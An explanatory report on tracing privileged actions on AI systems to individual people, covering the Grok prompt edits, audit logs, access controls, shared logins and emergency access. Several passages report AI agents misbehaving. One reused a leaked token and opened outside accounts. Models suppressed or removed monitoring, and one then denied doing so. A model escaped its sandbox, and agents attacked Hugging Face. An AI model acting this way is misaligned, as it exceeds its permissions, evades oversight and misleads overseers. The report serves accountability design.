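# Identifying the human operator behind privileged actions on AI systems: logs, exclusive sessions and handovers

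## Accounts, people and privileged actions

A privileged action is one that ordinary users cannot take and that can change, expose or stop an AI system or its safeguards. Some of the people who build and run the system can take such actions, which include rewriting its standing instructions, switching off a safety filter, copying the model and letting it act on other computers. The operator is the human being who takes the action or sets an AI program to take it. (AI companies often use the same word in a different sense, for a business that builds products on their models.) Identifying the operator afterwards depends on computer records and on what the organisation decided beforehand about who may act, whether two people can act at once, and how one person passes control to the next.

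### Two changes to Grok's instructions

The chatbot Grok answers users on Elon Musk's social network X. Its maker was called xAI in 2025; SpaceX has since bought the company and, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*, renamed it twice in 2026. Like other chatbots, Grok works from a system prompt, the high-level instructions that guide the bot (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*). The company supplies this prompt with every user's message, so editing it changes everyone's answers without retraining. Twice in 2025, someone made an edit that xAI then disowned.

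In February, days after xAI released a new version of Grok, users noticed a line in the prompt instructing it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, replied on X that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reverted the line once people pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. In another reply, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Babuschkin said he wished the employee had talked to him first. xAI's own review also reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live, according to The Decoder's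 *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

The change in May was harder to overlook because on the 14th Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on other subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions that drew such replies, including ones about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said the "unauthorized modification" was made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's existing code review for prompts. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from editing a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring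 team. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had also investigated and reversed the change.

The time xAI gave is also ambiguous. It wrote "PST", but California uses daylight time in May, so taken literally, the edit happened at 4:15 local time, not 3:15. That difference could change which people an investigator finds were logged in when the edit was made.

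xAI did not name anyone. Nor, as VentureBeat noted, did it give technical detail about what exactly had changed or how the change had slipped past approval. The reporters behind CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* asked whether the company had suspended or dismissed the employee and whether it meant to reveal the name, and had no answer by the time they published. The phrase "rogue employee" is itself shaky. It comes from a reply that Grok generated under xAI's post, and a chatbot's output about its own maker is not evidence of what the maker's records contain. xAI's statement stops short of attributing the edit to an employee, although the promise to stop employees from editing prompts without review points that way.

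Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI's logs identified the person. In February Babuschkin knew where the employee used to work, so the company clearly had someone in mind, but the name could have come from a log, a colleague or the employee's own admission. The "thorough investigation" that xAI announced in May is equally compatible with a log that led straight to one engineer and one that led only to a login shared by half a team. The lack of a published name is weak evidence either way, since an employer may have good reasons for keeping an employee's name from an angry public.

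### What else an insider can change

Restoring the old text undid both edits to the prompt, at least for later conversations. Other actions inside a company like xAI are harder to undo. xAI was a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are others. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Developers may also keep helpful-only models, which lack the safety training or filters of the public version. Staff use these inside the company, for instance to test how much dangerous help a model could give. An AI agent is a program in which a model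 not only answers but also runs commands, edits files or sends messages to carry out a task that a person has set. Giving an agent new permissions is therefore also a privileged action, and its effects may come hours later, when the person who granted the permissions has left work.

### Four questions about one edit

"Who did it?" sounds like one question. In a case like Grok's it is four, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

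1. Which account acted?
2. Which person was using that account?
3. What did the person know, and what could the person have prevented?
4. To whom must the person answer?

An account is the identity a computer system recognises, such as the username "prompt-admin". It may belong to one person, a team or nobody. A session is the period during which an account is logged in and can act, such as from 3:02 to 3:40 one morning. An audit log is a record of who did what, kept for later examination. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes it as a chronological record of system activities, covering accesses and the operations performed in a given period. An entry might read "03:15, prompt-admin, edited system prompt, succeeded". This shows which account acted, as long as nobody has tampered with the log and it covers the system where the edit took place. Some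 logs have recorded too little to identify even the account.

Attribution means establishing which person took an action, and the same log line is not enough to do that. If five engineers know the password to "prompt-admin", the log narrows the search to those five and anyone who has stolen the password from them. An investigator then needs other evidence, such as the serial number of the laptop that opened the session. For example, the investigator could attribute the 3:15 edit to one engineer by tracing it to a laptop the company issued to that engineer, then ruling out that anybody else had the laptop that night. How far the investigator gets depends mostly on choices the organisation made long before the edit, above all whether it gave each engineer a separate account. An AI agent that works through a person's own permissions makes attribution harder, because the log may record the agent's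 actions under that person's name.

Even if xAI's records identified the February employee beyond doubt, they could not show whether that employee understood that the new line would suppress criticism of the company's owner or saw it as a quick fix for an embarrassing answer. Babuschkin gave the second explanation, and the employee's own account has not appeared in public. Records can show whether a reviewer approved the edit, whether the editing tool displayed a warning, and whether the employee had signed a policy that required permission. These facts bear on blame, and they differ between the two incidents. In February, if The Decoder's report is right, a reviewer missed the line, so at least one other person could have prevented the harm. In May, the edit bypassed review. That looks worse for whoever made it, but xAI did not explain how it happened, and a badly configured tool can let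 someone bypass review by accident.

The last of the four concerns accountability. A person is accountable for an action if they are identified, have to explain it to someone, and may face consequences. For example, an engineer is accountable if they have to explain to a safety committee why the filter was off and the committee can withdraw their access. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the consequences only have to be possible, even if nobody imposes them. Without that possibility, the actor is only providing information.

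The remedy that xAI put first, publishing its prompts, provides transparency, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability because openness does not necessarily put anyone's conduct before a specific forum. Publishing the prompts lets anyone see a bad line, and this kind of openness worked in February, when users found the line before the company's managers did. But if a reader of the GitHub page objects to an edit, no one at the company has to reply, and the account that publishes a prompt may not belong to the engineer who wrote it.

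In large organisations, outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One solution is to hold the organisation to account as a single body, so that nobody has to identify the individuals involved. xAI's statement in May came close to this, since the explanation came from the company as a whole. Another is hierarchical: the person at the top takes the blame in front of outsiders and deals with subordinates internally. Babuschkin did nearly the reverse in February, when he cleared Musk and pointed to an employee whom the public could not question. Managers may have questioned employees in February and in May. That would have provided some accountability inside the company, but nobody outside could check it.

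### The Orange Book

The requirement that computers link actions to individual people predates every frontier AI developer. Its best-known early statement is the US *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The criteria graded computer systems by how far they could be trusted with classified information. They first appeared in August 1983, and the department adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*.

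Two of the six basic requirements came under the heading of accountability. The first, "identification", required the system to identify the individual seeking access and attach that identity to every active element that performed a security-relevant action. The second, also called "accountability", required it to keep and protect audit information so that an investigator could trace such actions "to the responsible party". Class C2, one of the lower grades, set out detailed requirements that carried over into the grades above. A C2 system had to be able to identify each user uniquely and link that identity to every auditable action the user took. For each event, it had to record the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. For a login, it also had to record where the request came from, such as the terminal number. The system had to record the actions of system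 administrators and security officers, protect the log from alteration and restrict who could read it.

A company that met these forty-year-old requirements for its prompt files could identify the account that made an edit at 3:15 in the morning, and would have a good start on identifying the person. The US Department of Defense also allowed for programs that act on a user's behalf, though it had nothing like an AI agent in mind. The requirements do not cover what happens after an action is traced, including who questions the responsible party, and they treat the user in the log as the responsible party.

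That narrower sense of accountability is still in use. Most of the definitions of the word in NIST's glossary concern the ability to trace actions "uniquely" to an entity. ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality, has nearly the same wording in its 2023 edition, as quoted by arc42. An entity need not be a person, so a system that traces every edit to "prompt-admin" could satisfy the definition even if five engineers share the password. Another definition in the glossary, closer to Bovens, makes an individual entrusted with equipment or information answerable to proper authority for its loss or misuse. Engineers and lawyers can therefore mean different things when they agree that a system provides accountability.

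Later security rules are also more specific about which actions should be recorded. A NIST requirement reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* obliges organisations to prevent ordinary users from executing "privileged functions" and to record the use of those functions in audit logs. Its examples are setting up accounts, checking a system's integrity, installing patches and managing cryptographic keys. These come from general computing and do not include rewriting a chatbot's system prompt. Computers store a system prompt like any other text, so an edit to it counts as privileged only if the developer has decided that it should.

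## Listing the privileged actions and who may take them

If an edit to a system prompt is privileged only because the developer decided so, someone at the company has to write that decision down, and do the same for every other action that could cause serious harm. This has to happen before logging starts, because engineers set up logs to capture particular events on particular systems. An unlisted action may still leave a trace, for instance because the service that stores the prompt file happens to keep old versions for 30 days. But that trace may show that the file changed without showing which account changed it, and the service may delete it before anyone asks for it.

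### Eight actions

A frontier developer's list would include at least these:

| Action | What one person could do | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or copying model weights | Take a copy away and run it without filters, or sell it | Not once the copy has left |
| Changing a system prompt | Change the answers that every user gets | It can restore the text, but users have already read the answers |
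| Altering or disabling a safeguard | Let dangerous requests through, or leave an agent unwatched | It can switch the safeguard back on, but may never learn what happened in between |
| Using a helpful-only model | Get help with an attack that the public model would refuse to give | It can end the access, but the person keeps what they learned |
| Starting or stopping a training run | Start a run that nobody has reviewed, or halt months of work | It can usually resume a stopped run from a saved copy, but cannot recall what a running model did outside the company |
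| Widening an agent's permissions | Let an agent delete data, spend money or reach outside computers | It can withdraw the permission, but often cannot reverse what the agent did |
| Releasing or withdrawing a model | Expose the public to an untested model, or cut off customers who rely on one | It can take a model on its own servers offline, but cannot recall published weights |
| Administering the logs | Erase the evidence of any other action on the list | Only from a copy that the same person could not reach |

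Widening an agent's permissions is easy to overlook, because the person who does it may see nothing happen. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, agents had open internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it. OpenAI reported that during the tests its model GPT-5.6 Sol, while looking for a way into a simulated network, reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside companies. The institute considers the combination of open access and no explicit instructions a possible cause. For the list, the privileged action was opening the internet connection, which a person did before the agent did anything.

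The entries should also describe effects, because people and agents can produce the same effect in several ways. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı* describes two cases from October 2026. In one, OpenAI's Sol model was repairing an evaluation system for a user who had told it not to send messages. The model applied that instruction to monitoring notifications too, which stopped an automatic alert from reaching the security team. Three days later, an Astra model removed the monitoring from some software while making it match a reference version, then told the user that it had not. According to OpenAI's description, neither task was to switch off monitoring. An entry that covered only the "disable" button in a safety tool would have missed both cases, although a person had set the agent to work in each.

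Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define "privileged tasks" as those that "materially shape the developer's AI research, development, or operational infrastructure". The six kinds are AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure. These are jobs that a company gives to a model, whereas a privileged action in this report is something a person does or sets an agent to do. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks inside the company, even if the public can also use it, because a public model that writes the company's training code can do as much damage as a secret one. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*,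 had counted only models that the developer keeps to itself.

The six kinds of task are still a useful check on a list of actions. Generating training data, for example, is one of the six but is missing from the table above. One person who set a model to write skewed training data could plant a behaviour in the company's next model, and even if someone noticed, removing it might take retraining. A developer that compared the two lists would probably add a ninth row for generating training data. A list drawn up from privileged tasks alone could also leave out the least reversible action, copying the weights to a private disk, because that is not a research task.

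### Who gets access

Stix and colleagues consider three groups that might get access to an internal model: the whole company, selected teams, or a few individuals such as the leadership. Access may include the system prompt. In their example, an employee who could write anything there could instruct the model to always act in that employee's interest.

Their main proposal is a written internal usage policy with tiers of access. Security researchers with clearance might have full access, while product and sales staff might have limited access or none. The tiers would narrow as models became more capable. Staff would take training before getting access. An oversight board would decide which employees could use a new model, audit their permissions regularly and review usage daily. They also suggest technical restrictions, including caps on how much a person can use a model, access tokens that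 expire, and rules, modelled on the dual control of nuclear weapons, that require several people to authorise an action.

Expiring access is especially useful for attribution because each grant can leave a record of who received the permission and for how long. With a standing privilege, a person or program holds the permission all the time. OpenAI reduced standing privileges in its research environments in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

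Permitting fewer people also leaves an investigator with fewer candidates to rule out. But Stix and colleagues point out that if only a handful of leaders can use the most capable model, hardly anyone else knows what it can do or what those leaders are using it for, and there is little meaningful oversight of them. Their proposals are a first prototype, adapted from industries that handle hazards such as dangerous pathogens and pesticides, and they acknowledge that very little is public about how AI companies manage internal access. The case for tiers therefore rests on analogy, though it is a fairly strong one for the weights, where a single copy is enough to do lasting harm.

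### Owner, operator and approver

Each entry on the list needs to name an owner, an operator and an approver. The owner decides who may take the action and under what conditions, and keeps that rule up to date. The operator takes the action. The approver agrees to a particular instance of the action before it happens.

Suppose a developer's list has only "safety team" beside the entry for switching off the filter on dangerous biology questions. On a Friday evening Osei, an engineer on that team, switches the filter off for a one-hour test and forgets to switch it back on, so it stays off until Monday.

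| Question on Monday | If the entry reads "safety team" | If the entry has three names |
|---|---|---|
| Who let the rule go without a time limit? | Each member assumed a colleague looked after the rule | Hall, the owner |
| Who switched the filter off? | Somebody on the safety team | Osei, the operator |
| Who agreed to it? | Osei, who took being on the team as approval | Brandt, the approver, who agreed to one hour |

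If the list names only the "safety team", no individual has to answer for the filter being off. Even if the log identifies Osei, he can reply that he is on the team and that the team was entitled to switch off the filter, while his colleagues can reply that he never asked them. If the list names three people, Osei has to explain why the filter was off over the weekend, Brandt has to explain why she did not check after an hour, and Hall has to explain why the tool did not turn the filter back on automatically.

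In a small company, Hall might also be the approver, but Osei could not, because an operator who approves their own action adds no check. The names also need dates, because people change jobs and an investigator who opens the list in December must be able to see who owned the rule in June.

### Controls without a named owner

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to find these names in public documents, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. No frontier developer publishes a single document saying who controls what inside the company, so they wrote one, which engineers call a concept of operations, for a generic developer. They drew on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, developers' other published reports on their models, and existing laws. They then analysed the document with a method developed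 in a 2015 Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, which identifies who exercises each control, what they do, what they do it to, and how they find out whether it worked. Where the sources did not mention something, they wrote "absent" rather than guess, except for practices so common in the industry that their omission means little.

The result was a table of 21 controls and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The sources described monitoring, code review and restrictions on agents in some detail. They were much thinner on who sets policy. Four control actions had no named person or body to carry them out:

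- keeping up to date the policy on which sensitive resources a model may reach, including as its access grows;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it;
- pausing or restricting the use of a model, or switching to a weaker one, if confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

They found a related gap in four mechanisms that the sources did describe: access controls, lists of commands an agent may run without asking, automated tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running programs). Each enforces a policy, but the sources did not identify who writes it. This matters most when small exceptions accumulate. A reviewer who sees one proposed change at a time may reasonably accept each of 40 new permissions for an agent, and no one has the job of noticing that the agent can now reach nearly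 everything. The reconstructed company has approvers, such as the person who allows a command that is not on the list, but few identifiable owners.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that an executive-level safety officer may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found no named person with the power to reduce deployment. This is less clear in their table, where the safety officer may also "authorise or restrict" deployment scope in decisions about scaling up. Even so, there is plainly no named person who can pull back a model that staff are already using. The gap is smaller for public releases, at least at OpenAI. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, a four-person panel led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter has the authority to halt a release, though Kolter himself said it can "request delays".

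Carlucci and colleagues caution that the missing owners may exist inside companies that have not disclosed them. They also note that the developer is a composite, so a gap in the table is not a finding about any real company, and that other analysts might have defined the controls differently. Their evidence therefore shows only that outsiders cannot tell from the published documents whom to question about, say, an agent's growing access. An investigator inside a company with a complete private list would not have that problem.

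OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May and not among their sources, supplies some of the missing detail. It lists five posts whose holders may propose changes to the framework, including the Chief Information Security Officer, and puts the legal department in charge of the process. For unreleased weights, OpenAI promises approval by several people and detailed logging, but the framework does not say who decides which staff may ask for that approval. It makes two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the law. A regulator therefore knows which companies to contact, but not who is responsible for any individual rule.

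Knowing who acted may matter even more than usual when the action involves the weights. The generic developer protects them with hardware keys, limits on how fast data can leave employees' devices, and short sessions for privileged accounts. Its security is designed to resist unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones. An engineer with permission to handle the weights could easily be sophisticated, so the developer may be unable to stop them and may have to rely on the prospect of being identified to deter them.

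### The power to stop a run

Uncertainty about who may stop a model can become urgent within minutes. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its monitoring would alert internal safety, security and research teams to concerning activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the teams were to pause the run immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

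On Sunday 20 September, a research model got past the internet restrictions on its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) reports that the first outside reply reached the model at 9:50, the monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The automatic stop failed, and someone ended the run by hand at 12:34. If the August procedure covered this run, as seems likely, its half-hour limit had expired two hours earlier.

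NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The confusion was about whether to stop the run, not who could stop it. Still, giving three teams the same duty makes it easy for each to wait for the others, and a named person with the power to decide would at least have had to settle the question.

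Naming that person would also put on record any decision to let a run continue. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, about agents moving around OpenAI's network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. A log that records only actions would have no entry for that decision, because nobody did anything to the system. The list can therefore require whoever has the power to stop a run to record each alert they dismiss, with a reason.

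In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction. Each job that uses an AI agent gets its own ID and must have an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to run (Raj, *Stopped in 35 secs*, 2026). The ID shows which job stopped. The instruction can come from "a person or monitoring system" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models*, 2026), a description that doesn't specify which people may give it. For a Sunday morning, for example, the list of authorised people would have to name the person on duty and whoever takes over if that person does not answer.

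## Tying each account to one person

A list of authorised people helps an investigator only if each account in the log belongs to one person and nobody else can use it. Organisations try to ensure this in five steps, which run from the day a person joins to the day they leave. The usual reference is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, fifth revision), a catalogue of requirements for US federal computer systems. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication (IA)* reproduces the current wording of its rules on identity. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services, so these rules apply to an AI developer mainly through what it sells to federal agencies, though it can also use them elsewhere.

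### From a passport to a login

On the day Osei, the engineer who left a filter off for a weekend, joined the company, someone compared his face with his passport. This showed that the person who turned up matched a document in Osei's name. A good forgery would defeat the check, and so would a remote employee who passes it and then lets a friend do the work. The company also has to be sure that its login reaches the same man. Control IA-5 in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to verify the recipient's identity when it first issues a password or key. IA-5(16), an addition that FedRAMP does not require at any level, has the recipient collect it in person or from a trusted outside party. Without a rule like this, if the company posts a key to Osei's flat, anyone who opens the envelope can use it.

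The second step is to give Osei an account that nobody else uses, as IA-2 requires. A log entry under "osei" then leads to one person, although it cannot show that he was using the account. The username also has to stay his. If he leaves in August and a new employee with the same surname gets "osei" in October, an investigator who reads the June log in December may question the wrong person. IA-4 bans the reuse of a username for a period that the organisation chooses. For attribution, that period should be at least as long as the organisation keeps its logs.

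Next, the company ties the account to something Osei knows or has. A password shows that whoever logged in knew it, and any number of people can know it at once. A hardware key, a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge from the computer, shows that whoever logged in had the key. Only one person can hold it at a time, and Osei will probably notice if it goes missing. It also resists phishing, in which a fake login page collects what the victim types, and FedRAMP requires phishing-resistant login for all staff accounts. But Osei can lend the key to a colleague or leave it in his laptop over lunch. Neither a password nor a key shows who was at the keyboard, so an investigator needs other evidence for that.

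A fingerprint ties an action more closely to one person, but it too can produce a false record. Koppel, Smith and colleagues, in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, describe a large city hospital that required a doctor's digital thumbprint on every death certificate. The thumbprint reader could recognise only one doctor, so that doctor signed all the certificates, including those for other doctors' patients. The system identified the signer correctly each time, but the record did not show which doctor had treated the patient.

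The fourth step deals with the hours after login. If Osei logs in at nine and someone switches off a filter from his session at three, the morning's login is weak evidence that Osei did it, because he may have walked away from an open laptop. The company can ask for the key again immediately before a privileged action. This shows that someone who had Osei's key was present when the filter was switched off, but not that the person understood what they were approving or that malicious software had not swapped one request for another. IA-11 requires fresh authentication in circumstances that each organisation defines. A developer that has already listed its privileged actions can use that list to define them.

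On Osei's last day, the company disables his account and takes back the key. The payment card industry's security standard, which myctrl.tools reproduces, requires organisations to revoke a leaver's access immediately. If the company records the time, an investigator knows that any later use of the account was unauthorised. The company cannot take back a password that Osei shared with his team and still remembers, so IA-5 requires a new password for a group account whenever its membership changes. Organisations do not always do this. *How Strong are Passwords Used to Protect Personal Health Information* describes clinical trial sites where everyone working on a trial often used one password for all its protected files. Many sites had no formal process for changing shared passwords after someone left, and people generally stayed on the access list after the trial ended.

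### Accounts that cannot be personal

On a Linux server, the root account comes with the operating system and can do almost anything on the machine, including copying files, stopping a training job and altering the logs stored there. Söhner (2014) points out in *Privileged User Password Management in Shared Environments* that many network devices and software products arrive with a similar built-in account, and that administrators sometimes leave the factory password in place. He adds that administrators often share such accounts, with the same result as the shared "prompt-admin" password.

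IA-2 requires every user to have a unique identity, but NIST's explanation of the control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 IA-2 Mappings*, exempts people who have permission to use a group password without logging in individually. IA-2(5) closes this gap by requiring each person who shares an account to log in as themselves before getting access to it. A separate control, AC-2(9), covers restrictions on the use of shared and group accounts. FedRAMP applies IA-2(5) to Classes C and D, its more demanding classes of service, but not to Class B.

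Osei might log in to a gateway with his own account and key, and the gateway would open a root session for him. The server's log then shows that "root" deleted a file at 3:15, and the gateway's log shows that "osei" held a root session on that server from 3:02 to 3:40. An investigator needs both logs, and the method works only if nobody can bypass the gateway. If Osei knows the root password, he can connect directly to the server the following night, and the only name recorded will be "root". For this reason companies keep such passwords in a password vault, a program that supplies them to people who have identified themselves and can change them after each use. If Brandt has a root session open at the same time as Osei, the two logs may not show which of them did what, which is one reason to check out the account to one person at a time.

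Businesses that handle payment cards work under a stricter rule. Their standard, PCI DSS, comes from the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council. PCI SSC's *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* explains that the requirement covers every shared login, including admin and root, and that organisations must prevent the use of shared logins except in exceptional circumstances. WithPCI's *8.2.2 Group, shared, or generic IDs, or other shared authentication credentials* reproduces the text from version 4.0.1, which sets six conditions. The organisation must:

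- block the account unless an exceptional circumstance calls for it;
- limit its use to the time that the circumstance requires;
- document the business reason;
- have management explicitly approve the use;
- confirm the individual's identity before granting access;
- be able to attribute every action to an individual user.

IA-2(5) covers only the fifth of these conditions. It allows a shared account to be in use all day as long as each person logs in individually first, whereas PCI DSS allows each use only as an exception. PCI DSS protects card data, so it would not apply to a server that holds model weights, but its conditions suit such a server because few people should need root there, and only rarely. They would be impractical on a research cluster. If 50 engineers each needed root several times a day, managers would be approving hundreds of requests a day without time to read them.

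### Why people share logins

All of this assumes that people keep their logins to themselves, but they often share them. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where many countries legally require a separate account for each staff member.

*Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of Israeli medical staff and students. The researchers expected people to be reluctant to admit giving away a password, so they asked respondents whether they had ever received a colleague's. Of the 299 people who answered, 220 (73.6%) said yes. The 171 who gave a number had received 4.75 sets of credentials on average, and one had received 25. All 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) had used or at least received a colleague's credentials, compared with 38 of 66 nurses.

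The 73.6% is probably too high for medical staff in general. The researchers recruited colleagues and members of Facebook groups, and people with experience of password sharing may have been more likely to respond. The researchers estimate that about 2,500 people saw the invitation. Even if none of the non-respondents had ever received a colleague's password, the share would be about 9%, which is a lot for a practice that the rules forbid. The question covered a respondent's whole career, so it doesn't show how often sharing happens in a given month.

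The reasons are more useful to a designer than the total. Among students, 77% said they needed the system for their duties but had no account, compared with 28% of working staff. Among interns, 69% said their permissions did not let them do their job, compared with 24% of everyone else. Hassidim and colleagues explain that students in Israel can change departments as often as every week, but registering a new user is slow. At night, senior doctors also hand administrative work to juniors whose accounts don't allow it. Nurses gave both reasons much less often. The researchers suggest that this is because regulations define a nurse's tasks precisely, so the hospital can match the account to the job, and nurses pass anything outside those tasks to a doctor.

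Koppel and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security experts and IT managers. They saw whole hospital units share one password for a medical device, with the password taped to the device. At one hospital, staff put polystyrene cups over the sensors that were meant to log people out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard so that no session timed out. The paper also cites an earlier researcher, Heckle, who saw clinicians leave their sessions open for the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training. One hospital technician used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports, which a log would have recorded as the physician's work.

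Koppel and colleagues collected examples of workarounds but did not count them, so their paper cannot show how common each one is. Asking people directly may not show this either. In interviews at another hospital, described in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most staff denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team acknowledged that it happened. Workarounds also occur outside medicine. Penn Current's *When good computer users do bad things* (2014) describes defence workers who had to choose a new password every 90 days. They phoned the help desk, said they had forgotten the password, and kept using the old one.

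One physician told Koppel and colleagues that the clinic's dictation system timed out after five minutes and that logging back in took one minute. The physician estimated that this added up to almost an hour and a half over a 14-hour day, which is nearly 90 logins, or about one every nine minutes. With a hardware key that took two seconds, the same number of logins would take three minutes, and leaving a session open for a colleague would save much less time.

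The evidence suggests that slow logins lead people to share accounts, so an AI developer should make logging in quick and ask for fresh authentication before privileged actions instead of every few minutes. The evidence is stronger still that delays in granting accounts and permissions lead to sharing. The survey respondents borrowed credentials because they had no account or too few permissions, and a contractor who starts work on Monday and gets an account on Thursday is in the same position as an Israeli medical student. No study here tested whether faster logins or earlier accounts reduce sharing, and an AI company has fewer people changing jobs every week than a teaching hospital does. But engineers also face urgent problems at night, when whoever is awake may lack the necessary permissions.

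Stricter authentication alone could make things worse. Hassidim and colleagues warn that staff may leave smart cards out for each other just as they share passwords, and that fingerprint readers may lead them to go back to using paper. An engineer might similarly turn to a private copy of a model on a server that the company doesn't monitor.

### Emergency access

People sometimes need a permission they don't have, such as when an agent is deleting customer data at night and the only engineer awake isn't allowed to stop it. Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, lets that engineer bypass the normal rules, sets off an alarm and leads to a review. PCI SSC gives a password vault as one way to provide it. The engineer identifies herself to the vault, which supplies the emergency password, alerts the security team and changes the password when she has finished. If the company instead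 keeps the password in a sealed envelope, the log will show that the account "emergency1" stopped the agent, but not who was using it.

Hassidim and colleagues propose a narrower version for hospitals. Every role would have an option that grants maximum privileges for a single action, and using it would notify a senior physician or the security officer. A junior doctor could then make an urgent decision under their own name instead of a colleague's. The same idea would work for stopping an agent, which takes one command, but it would be dangerous for model weights, because a single action is enough to copy them.

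Emergency access becomes routine when it is easier to get than ordinary permission. Suppose an ordinary request takes two days and the emergency route takes ten seconds. Engineers start using the emergency route for jobs that are merely inconvenient to postpone. A reviewer who used to get two alarms a month, and phoned the person each time, now gets 200 a month and approves them in batches. Once engineers notice that nobody phones, they have no reason left to wait for ordinary permission. The log still correctly records who used emergency access, but the reviewer no longer distinguishes emergencies from abuse.

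The company can slow this down by counting how often people use the emergency route and for what. If the on-call engineer uses it every weekend to restart the same job, the owner of that action should add the permission to the on-call role. Requiring people to type a reason might also help. *Justifying Breaking the Glass*, by Eargle, Vance and colleagues, proposes laboratory experiments on whether this would deter unwarranted emergency access and make people more confident about using it when they should. The paper is a research plan and has no results.

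### Whether being identifiable changes behaviour

A personal account helps investigators after an incident, and it might also prevent some incidents if people behave differently when they know their name is in the log. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2013), in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, tested this with written scenarios. Participants' stated intention to break access rules fell substantially when they were identifiable, knew about logging, knew about audits, or were aware of other people on the system.

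Two years later, *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, by the same researchers (Vance, Lowry and Eggett), tested screen designs on 318 employees of a large private US university who could open the academic records of about 1.5 million people. Each participant read a story in which an employee breaks the rules by looking up or handing over a record. They then saw four versions of the system's login screen, drawn at random from 16. Each version showed or hid each of four features, one of which was a panel with the participant's own photo, name, employee number, job title and department. For every version, participants rated how likely they were to do what the employee in the story did, from 0 to 10, and how accountable they would feel, from 3 to 21. This gave 1,272 ratings.

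| Feature on the screen | Rise in felt accountability (points) | Share of the scale's 18-point range |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own photo and details | 0.79 | 4.4% |
| Signs that someone evaluates users' activity | 1.12 | 6.2% |
| Signs that the system monitors activity | 1.21 | 6.7% |
| Signs of other users on the system | 0.32 | 1.8% |

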